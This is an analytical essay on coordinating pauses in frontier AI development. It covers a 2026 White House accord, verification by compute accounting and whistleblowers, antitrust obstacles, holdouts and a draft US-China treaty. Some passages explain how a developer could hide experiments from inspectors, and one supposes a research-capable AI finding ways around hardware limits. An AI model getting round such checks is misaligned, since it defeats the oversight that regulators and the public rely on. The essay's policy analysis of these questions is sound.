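President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the broadest commitment American developers have made to outside checks. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft trains its own large models, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and didn't sign.

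The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator independently checks the same thing. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

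Under the accord, companies promise to monitor capabilities, but no score would oblige them to act, individually or jointly, and none has to slow down because of what another finds. In the passages that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, the closest they come to joint action is a promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or single method of testing. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as intended even if the company was training a model far beyond any level its rivals considered safe.

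On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on two sets of deadlines, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a date risks only embarrassment. The accord may still be useful, though. If every large American developer has an auditor with some inside access by January, a later agreement could give those auditors a common test and a numerical threshold to watch for. Otherwise, the companies would have to spend months hiring auditors and negotiating access after agreeing to a threshold.

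The federal government has taken on only a small part of the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Neither can order a company to stop. State governments have more conventional powers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not show a hired evaluator, but it usually begins after the harm and can take years.

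### What an inspector could see during a pause

Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. If a run takes 100,000 chips, and each chip with its cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, the run draws 150 megawatts for months. The electricity company and the data centre's staff would notice. Power use would help them distinguish training from serving customers, because customer demand usually falls at night while training continues, but a developer could keep power use steady by running other permitted work at night.

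An inspector with access to the company's records could do better by accounting for every chip. Suppose Cedar's 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Customers use 1.5 million and permitted safety research uses 0.6 million, which leaves 0.3 million for Cedar to explain. Over a 90-day pause, that gap would add up to 27 million chip-hours, or about 11% of a 100-day training run on all of Cedar's chips.

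The same method misses small experiments. If the records are accurate to within 5%, Cedar could hide 120,000 chip-hours a day, or 10.8 million over the 90 days. An experiment that uses 100 chips for a day takes 2,400 chip-hours, so Cedar could hide 4,500 such experiments. It couldn't train a new frontier model this way, but it might well find improvements that would make its next model much better.

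A slowdown is harder to check than a complete stop. When all large training runs must cease, any large run is a breach. If a developer may still train models up to a certain size, an inspector has to work out whether a known run is larger than the developer declared, or uses a better method that makes its size a misleading guide to the model's capability.

Employees can report what the records leave out. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that somebody does. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. Large runs need many engineers, so staff reports should be a fairly good way to detect them, particularly if evaluators can interview people in private, as METR has proposed. Reports are less effective for detecting algorithmic research, which a few people can do with a few chips. They will also become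 less useful as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know about it.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally. A company that had promised to wait 90 days before using its new model for research could break the promise without training a model, releasing one or buying chips. An evaluator embedded in the company could check its logs, provided they were complete. If the promise exempted safety work, the evaluator would have to read what the model did as well as count how often it was used.

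Frequent checks would limit what a firm could gain by cheating, even if inspectors missed the breach at first. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, six months of secret racing gave a firm a three-month lead, so a firm caught after one month would gain only about two weeks. Monthly inspections would protect Alder and Birch reasonably well against a secret training run at Cedar, but much less well against a small team there with a good idea.

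## Competition law

The auditors, notices and inspections that make a joint pause believable would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had agreed to stop competing. In the United States, that agreement may be illegal even if the companies have good reasons for it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition (or antitrust) statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court doesn't consider the reasons for it.

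An output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce or develop less, is normally illegal per se. A joint pause looks a lot like one, because companies that sell rival products agree to stop making better ones.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can sue, and customers who win collect three times their loss. If a court found that a six-month pause left 20 million subscriptions worth $3 a month less than they would have been with competition, the loss would be $360 million and the companies would owe $1.08 billion.

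### Two Supreme Court cases

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs American college sport had limited the number of football games on television. The Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court still considered the association's reasons, since a sports league can't exist unless rival teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, but it ruled against the association.

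Developers could argue that safe AGI, like a football game, can't exist unless rivals cooperate, in this case by agreeing on how fast to build it. The comparison is imperfect because one developer can build and sell a model alone.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle. The society defended the ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the society couldn't justify its ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. Developers who say they must pause because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument, and it could fail even under the rule of reason.

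### Slowing down with and without a contract

A developer that decides on its own to slow down doesn't violate Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule therefore raise little concern. Even when several companies slow down at the same time, plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, because parallel behaviour alone isn't enough under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). This helps developers who coordinate on a focal point. If OpenAI published a perplexity score at which it would stop, and others stopped there because each expected the rest to, a plaintiff would struggle to prove a conspiracy. Proving one would get easier the more the companies discussed the score with each other.

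A lawsuit is already testing where discussion becomes agreement. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement on 12 September by publicly endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" closely follows the engineers' case. The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually, and they cite the July employees' statement as an earlier sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

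The claim looks weak because the replies to Amodei did not commit anyone to a particular speed. The July statement asked for government support, and American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government to act. But the plaintiffs sued six days after an essay and some friendly replies, so a signed pause would probably draw a lawsuit within a week.

The contract between Alder, Birch and Cedar would be much easier to attack because it sets out who stops, when and for how long. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection) also prove that there is an agreement and what its terms are. A price-fixing cartel needs the same features, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. A lawyer trying to make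 the contract legally safer would therefore want to remove the clauses that give Alder a reason to trust Cedar.

The contract might also be unenforceable. If Cedar kept training and Alder sued for the agreed penalty, Cedar could argue that the promise was illegal from the start. Courts won't normally enforce a promise if keeping it would break the law, so the penalty might not deter anyone.

### One auditor, or one speed limit

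Felstead thinks separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend than one contract between rivals, but not safe, because a failed test at one company still stops work at another. He thinks an independent auditor with objective tests that leave no room for discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. This conflicts with Alaga and Schuett's view that whoever ends a pause will probably need discretion.

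The auditor must also be careful about what it tells one developer about another. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that in recent American cases about software that recommends prices to competing sellers, liability depended on whether the software pooled the sellers' non-public data. An auditor that told Birch about Cedar's unreleased model would also be sharing a competitor's non-public information, although it isn't a pricing tool. Announcing only that a developer has crossed the threshold would reduce this risk, but the instruction to stop would still depend on Cedar's private result.

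A shared rate limit has the same problem as a pause, since an agreement to develop more slowly also restricts output. The wording could matter a great deal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers made their own position harder by asking for a slowdown. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he says they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and presented later releases as merely a consequence.

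By this reasoning, a joint cap on training compute is the riskiest form of pacing because it resembles a production quota. A common standard for monitoring is legally safer because a developer that meets it early can then go as fast as it likes. OpenAI's proposal contains both kinds of rule, and its requirement for safeguards at each threshold would be easier to defend than its limit on how far AI may exceed human capabilities. But a court would consider a standard's effect as well as its wording, and a standard that everyone knew no company could meet for two years would have the effect of a two-year pause.

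### Assisting a rival or merging with it

OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing with a rival close to AGI. Assisting that rival, as the charter promises, would take an agreement, which Felstead notes could count as a restriction of output. An agreement to lend chips for safety research would be much easier to defend than an agreement to withdraw OpenAI's models.

A full merger largely avoids Section 1, because a company can't conspire with itself. But it has to pass review under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that harm competition. The 2023 merger guidelines measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Five developers with equal shares score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the score is 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. The guidelines presume harm when a merger raises the score by more than 100 to a total above 1,800,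 so this merger would far exceed both thresholds.

Five is a realistic count of frontier AI developers. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic official Ryan Baasch says the country is "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and sees no concentration problem. Having that many competitors gives officials a reason to leave the developers alone, but a merger between two of them would weaken that reason.

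A company can sometimes sell itself to a competitor by showing that it would otherwise fail. It must be in grave danger of going out of business, have little hope of recovering through bankruptcy, and have searched in good faith for a buyer less harmful to competition. The FTC applies this test strictly. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* describes how the FTC objected when a struggling Ohio hospital, which lost more than $37 million in 2025, tried to join a local competitor. A developer that quit the AGI race for safety reasons while it still had billions of dollars could not meet the test. If it waited until it was nearly bankrupt, it would have little left to contribute.

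### Whether the fear exceeds the risk

The engineers' case differs from a joint pause in ways that could matter to a court. The engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, however safe, while a pause would cover only models related to one that had failed a test. Most victims of an AI catastrophe also wouldn't be customers, so they couldn't protect themselves by choosing a safer supplier. For reasons like these, Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to monitored pauses triggered by evaluations. Courts also have no experience with such pauses, and they sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements.

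Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output, presumably because a catastrophe would reduce output far more than a pause would. He also thinks the ancillary restraints doctrine protects such agreements. The doctrine allows competitors to accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate collaboration. A bare promise to stop training is not part of such a collaboration, so developers would have a better case if they ran a joint laboratory to study the model that failed and paused similar training only during that study.

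Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a September post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start giving people confidence in its safety. That month, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the antitrust division, agrees that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, but he also says in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. These statements are reassuring about joint tests and warnings, but none supports a promise to stop training.

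Fear of a lawsuit may prevent cooperation that a court would have allowed. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead expects most safety collaboration to survive a legal challenge, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state officials who needn't follow federal policy. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust liability may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, though they may equally have wanted to protect trade secrets. A company that doesn't want to pause can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its concern is real.

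### What the agencies could do

The Justice Department and the FTC could say which agreements they would not challenge. Their guidelines of 2000 did this for collaborations between competitors in general, until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and several other submissions contained similar requests.

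As of 3 December 2026, the inquiry has produced no publicly known new guidelines. Comments closed in May, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines in July. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. On 17 November, the Chamber was still asking experts whether an agreed slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

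Restoring the old guidelines wouldn't help much. Their "safety zone" covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. If two of five frontier developers worked together, three would remain and the zone might apply. It wouldn't cover a pause that included all five, which is the kind of pause most likely to work.

In 2014 the agencies also issued guidance on a single subject, saying that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement for AI would help an auditor or an industry body pass on warnings, but Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

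Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. According to ProMarket, the department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. Unlike those suppliers, who wanted to produce more, developers in a pause would want permission to produce less. Still, Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division this autumn, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

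A letter or a guideline doesn't stop customers or states from suing, and a later administration can change its mind. Informal approval gives even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that slowed down with its rivals in the spirit of the accord couldn't claim that the law had required the slowdown.

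### What Congress could do

Congress has protected cooperation between competitors before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to organisations that develop standards. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, which in the subscription example would be $360 million instead of $1.08 billion. A joint safety laboratory would probably qualify, but a pause probably wouldn't, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

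Felstead proposes amending the act to cover pauses that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review, and only narrowly defined triggers would count. A coordination point with a published threshold and an outside adjudicator fits this description well. The developers would be able to justify the pause before a court ruled, though they could still lose.

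The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further on a narrower subject, exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance relating to "frontier model risk". The draft exemption would protect Cedar when it warned Birch about a dangerous model, but it isn't clear that it would protect Birch's promise to stop in response.

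Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by imposing the threshold itself, as Amodei's proposed law would. A company isn't conspiring with anyone if it stops because a statute requires it to. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, and the least likely in the near term. The law would have to require the stop or let an agency order it. If it only encouraged developers to agree on a threshold, their agreement would raise the same difficulties.

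### Europe

An American safe harbour wouldn't protect the same companies in the European Union. According to Mayer Brown, a concerted practice or an exchange of information can break EU competition law even without a formal agreement. EU rules exempt some joint research, but generally not agreements to limit output.

European law can also punish companies for agreeing to limit their safety efforts. Clubic reports that carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers that set a common safety standard should therefore leave every member free to exceed it.

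### Which remedies would also protect a cartel

Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep new competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

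Their suspicion is reasonable because almost any agreement to compete less can be presented as a safety measure. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar agree never to sell their safest models for less than $50 a month, so that they can afford more safety research. This is price fixing, and customers would pay the fixed price whether or not the companies did the research. The remedies differ in how far they would allow such agreements.

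| Remedy | Protection for a joint pause | Collusion it could shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or a business review letter | Weak, since states and customers can still sue | Little, since the agencies can still act against abuse |
| Amended research act | Moderate, through the rule of reason and lower damages | Some pauses with thin safety reasons, but not price fixing |
| Exemption for sharing risk information | Covers the warning, perhaps not the stop | Swapping release dates or product plans as "risk information" |
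| Broad exemption for safety coordination | Strong | Price floors, divided markets and delays that members call safety measures |
| Law that imposes the threshold | Strong for the stops it requires | None directly, though incumbents may lobby for rules that exclude new competitors |

The broad exemption is the worst of these because the companies would largely decide what counted as safety. The amended research act seems the best option until Congress is willing to impose a threshold. Its protection could expire after a year or two, apply only if the agreement is published, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. A real pause doesn't require developers to know each other's prices, so these conditions would place very little burden on honest ones.

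## Developers and countries outside the agreement

Congress could require every developer in the United States to stop at a threshold, but it can't require this of a developer in China. A holdout is a company or country that can reach the frontier but hasn't joined the agreement. A holdout's models could cause a catastrophe whatever the members do, and its progress limits how long the members will be willing to wait.

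Suppose a fourth developer, Dogwood, refuses to join Alder, Birch and Cedar, and is four months behind Cedar when the three stop training. In the earlier example they stopped for about six months, so Dogwood would lead for the last two. Cedar would expect this, and would probably press for an easier exit test or break the agreement.

### How large the gaps are

The leading American developers are only months apart, and in November 2026 Amodei estimated that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a narrow lead helps to justify them. But researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt development altogether, had reached a similar figure a year earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*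 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and modify, also trail the leading models. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it ranked first among open-weight models. Points don't convert neatly into months, but the top score had risen from 53 to 58 in about three weeks, so a 12-point gap may not mean a long delay.

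| Gap | Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between leading American developers | Rarely more than a few months | November 2026 | Amodei's judgement |
| American lead over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | November 2026 | Amodei's judgement |
| American lead over the nearest Chinese company | About 6 months | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues, citing Artificial Analysis |
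| American and Chinese lead over everyone else | Probably a couple of years | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues, citing Artificial Analysis |
| Closed models' lead over open-weight ones | 58 points against 46.3 | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, with Xiaomi's figure for its own model |

Public comparisons cover only released models, so the American lead could be longer than it appears if American companies hold back better models than Chinese companies do. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes democracies as having a substantial lead in computing power, but Chinese developers as not far behind in model intelligence.

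### What a delay costs

A six-week delay uses up about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month lead. Four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. If one American developer were three months ahead of another, a single six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead.

These figures assume that the members make no progress during the delay while the holdout continues at full speed. Most real delays slow the members less. Anthropic, for example, kept doing research while it postponed pretraining its next model. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that such a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He also estimates the delay from waiting periods before developers use new models in research. The table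 compares these delays with the lead, assuming they don't slow the holdout.

| Slowdown | Estimated delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop for six weeks | 6 weeks | 23% | 12% |
| Six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2% | Under 1% |
| 14-day waiting period, until AI research is fully automated | 2 weeks | 8% | 4% |
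| 14-day waiting period, until nearly all white-collar work is automated | 4 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, until AI research is fully automated | 2 months | 33% | 17% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, until nearly all white-collar work is automated | 3.5 to 5 months | 58 to 83% | 29 to 42% |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer waiting period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, they show that a developer gives up little of its lead by accepting a symbolic limit but much of it by accepting a serious one. Amodei's proposed waiting period could eliminate most of a six-month US lead, unless China adopted it too or something else slowed Chinese developers.

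### When holdouts copy the leaders

Leaders lose less of their lead by delaying if the holdouts depend on copying them. Suppose Cedar expects to reach a new level of capability at the beginning of July, and Dogwood at the beginning of January. Cedar then delays by six weeks, to the middle of August. If Dogwood does its own research, it still arrives in January, and Cedar's lead falls from six months to four and a half. But if Dogwood copies Cedar and always needs six months to do it, Dogwood arrives in the middle of February and the lead remains six months.

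Most holdouts probably do some of each. If a share *c* of a holdout's progress depends on the leaders, a rough estimate of the lead they lose is

lost lead = delay × (1 − *c*)

With *c* at one half, a six-week delay costs three weeks, or 12% of a six-month lead and 6% of a twelve-month one.

Nobody has a good public estimate of *c*. Holdouts can copy by reading published research, stealing weights, or distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (2026), the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If the accusation is true, *c* is well above zero, but large-scale theft doesn't prove that a country couldn't progress without it.

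A holdout that could only copy the members' work would stall once it reached their level, so the members could pause for much longer than their lead without being overtaken. Stalling becomes less likely as AI does more of the research, because a holdout that had copied a model good enough to do research could use it to find its own improvements. A rival that depended on copying in 2025 may therefore not depend on it in 2027.

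### Clauses that depend on who joins

An agreement can protect its members by binding them only if certain rivals join. Alder, Birch and Cedar might sign now but not be bound until Dogwood signs too. This keeps them from giving up a lead to Dogwood, but it also lets Dogwood stop the agreement from taking effect, or demand some of Cedar's chips in return for signing.

The list of required members should include every developer that could catch up before the stop ends, so a longer stop gives more parties a veto. For a stop of three months, the leading American developers may be enough. A one-year stop also has to include the leading Chinese developers. A stop of several years has to include anyone able to get enough chips, and governments would have to negotiate it.

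A list of named companies can also go out of date. A company founded after the signing might reach the frontier, or a listed one might stop developing frontier models, leaving the others waiting for a signature that no longer matters. A description would last longer, such as "any developer whose best model has at least half the time horizon of the leading one", but somebody would then have to test models from companies that haven't joined and may not cooperate.

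The members could instead begin the pause without Dogwood and keep a right to resume development if it comes too close. If time horizons double every four months, Dogwood is four months behind when its best model reaches half the time horizon of the members' best, so the members might set the restart point there. This makes it less risky to sign early. But the members would resume racing when the race was closest, which is when the models of competitive pressure predict that developers will take the fewest precautions. They would also have to judge Dogwood by its released models, and an alarming rumour about an unreleased one could end the pause.

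### Keeping chips and weights from rivals

Restricting chips and protecting weights can slow a holdout without its consent. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Amodei argued in September for tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger safeguards against theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

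If export controls cut a holdout's speed by a third, it needs nine months to cover a gap it would have covered in six. A six-week stop then uses 15% of the lead instead of 23%. Better security matters at least as much, because a theft of Cedar's weights could immediately give Dogwood four months of progress. But export controls don't affect an American holdout, and they may take a year or two to slow one that already has enough chips.

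*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article applies a model by Roussel and colleagues in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The article therefore criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

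This is a good argument against relying on chip controls to make China want to pause, but a weaker one against using them to buy time, because a country that is behind will progress more slowly with fewer chips, even if it is just as determined to win. The two aims interfere with each other, since a government that is cutting off China's chips will find it harder to persuade Beijing that a joint slowdown isn't a trick. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI, TAG24 reports.

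### An agreement between states

Governments can bind all their own developers, so an agreement between the United States and China would bring in the most capable holdouts. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay sets out four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT arms-control agreements. The article argues that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

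Scher and colleagues propose to deal with this by letting inspectors in and limiting things the inspectors can count. They provide the full text of a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff.

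The draft sets limits on training compute:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run at the site, and developers may use only approved techniques |
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²³, for further training of models built before the agreement | Banned |

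By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, including well-known ones such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, because no government could recall every copy. The last rule is meant to stop them from making those models much more capable.

Within 120 days, every country in the coalition would have to find its AI chips and move any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly train a banned model on a small unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with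 as few as 10,000 H100s. Governments would look for smaller ones using sales records, mandatory reports and police investigations.

The draft also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but consider it necessary, because the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start. Some advances are more sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, which makes enforcement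 somewhat more manageable.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would also use their own intelligence operations to check compliance, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

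Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, holdouts would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition could then impose sanctions, and if a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take "drastic actions" to stop it. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear powers down but didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. They want something stricter because they think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. A government that doubts this will think the plan risks a conflict between states to prevent a danger that may not exist.

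### Fixed limits now or a trigger later

Alder, Birch and Cedar carry on until a model reaches 160 hours. Under the MIRI draft, countries would stop large training runs as soon as the agreement took effect, whatever the models could do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute instead because it is known before training. They set the limit low because they consider setting it too high far more dangerous than setting it too low.

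They have two further reasons not to wait. First, a capability trigger takes effect only once the dangerous model exists, so governments then have to control its use and guard its weights as well as prevent new training. If the model can do AI research, it might also find ways around the limits on hardware. Second, each year of delay adds more chips to track and gives governments more time to build secret facilities.

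The worry about hidden hardware is more a reason to track chips early than to stop training early. Countries could count and monitor their chips now and agree to stop large training runs later, at a capability threshold. They might still train a dangerous model by mistake before they stop. A low threshold with a large safety margin would reduce that risk, though it wouldn't protect against a sudden jump in capability.

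The draft includes a kind of capability trigger. If inspectors see worrying abilities in a permitted run, the technical staff can pause that run or every run of its type. Restrictions might end once alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on methods that work, which could take decades.

People who expect alignment to take that long have good reason to prefer fixed limits, because the first dangerous model might arrive before anyone could control it. For those who are unsure, an agreement with a trigger requires less today and is easier to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their full agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

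### Where governments stand

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to "keep it that way", and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to KIOS's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he called the fear of AI "a hoax", as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord, which doesn't require any company to slow down.

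Congress hasn't taken a common position. KIOS reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and wanted technology companies to take the lead on safer AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a full pause on self-improving AI, Hürriyet Daily News reports. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop pretending that they needed permission. A company can stop alone, as Sacks says, but that doesn't keep holdouts from continuing.

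Trump has rejected a slowdown but agreed to talk to China about AI. He and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments. At their Washington summit in late September, they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The US calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

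By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. These announcements do not commit either country to slow down at any level of capability.

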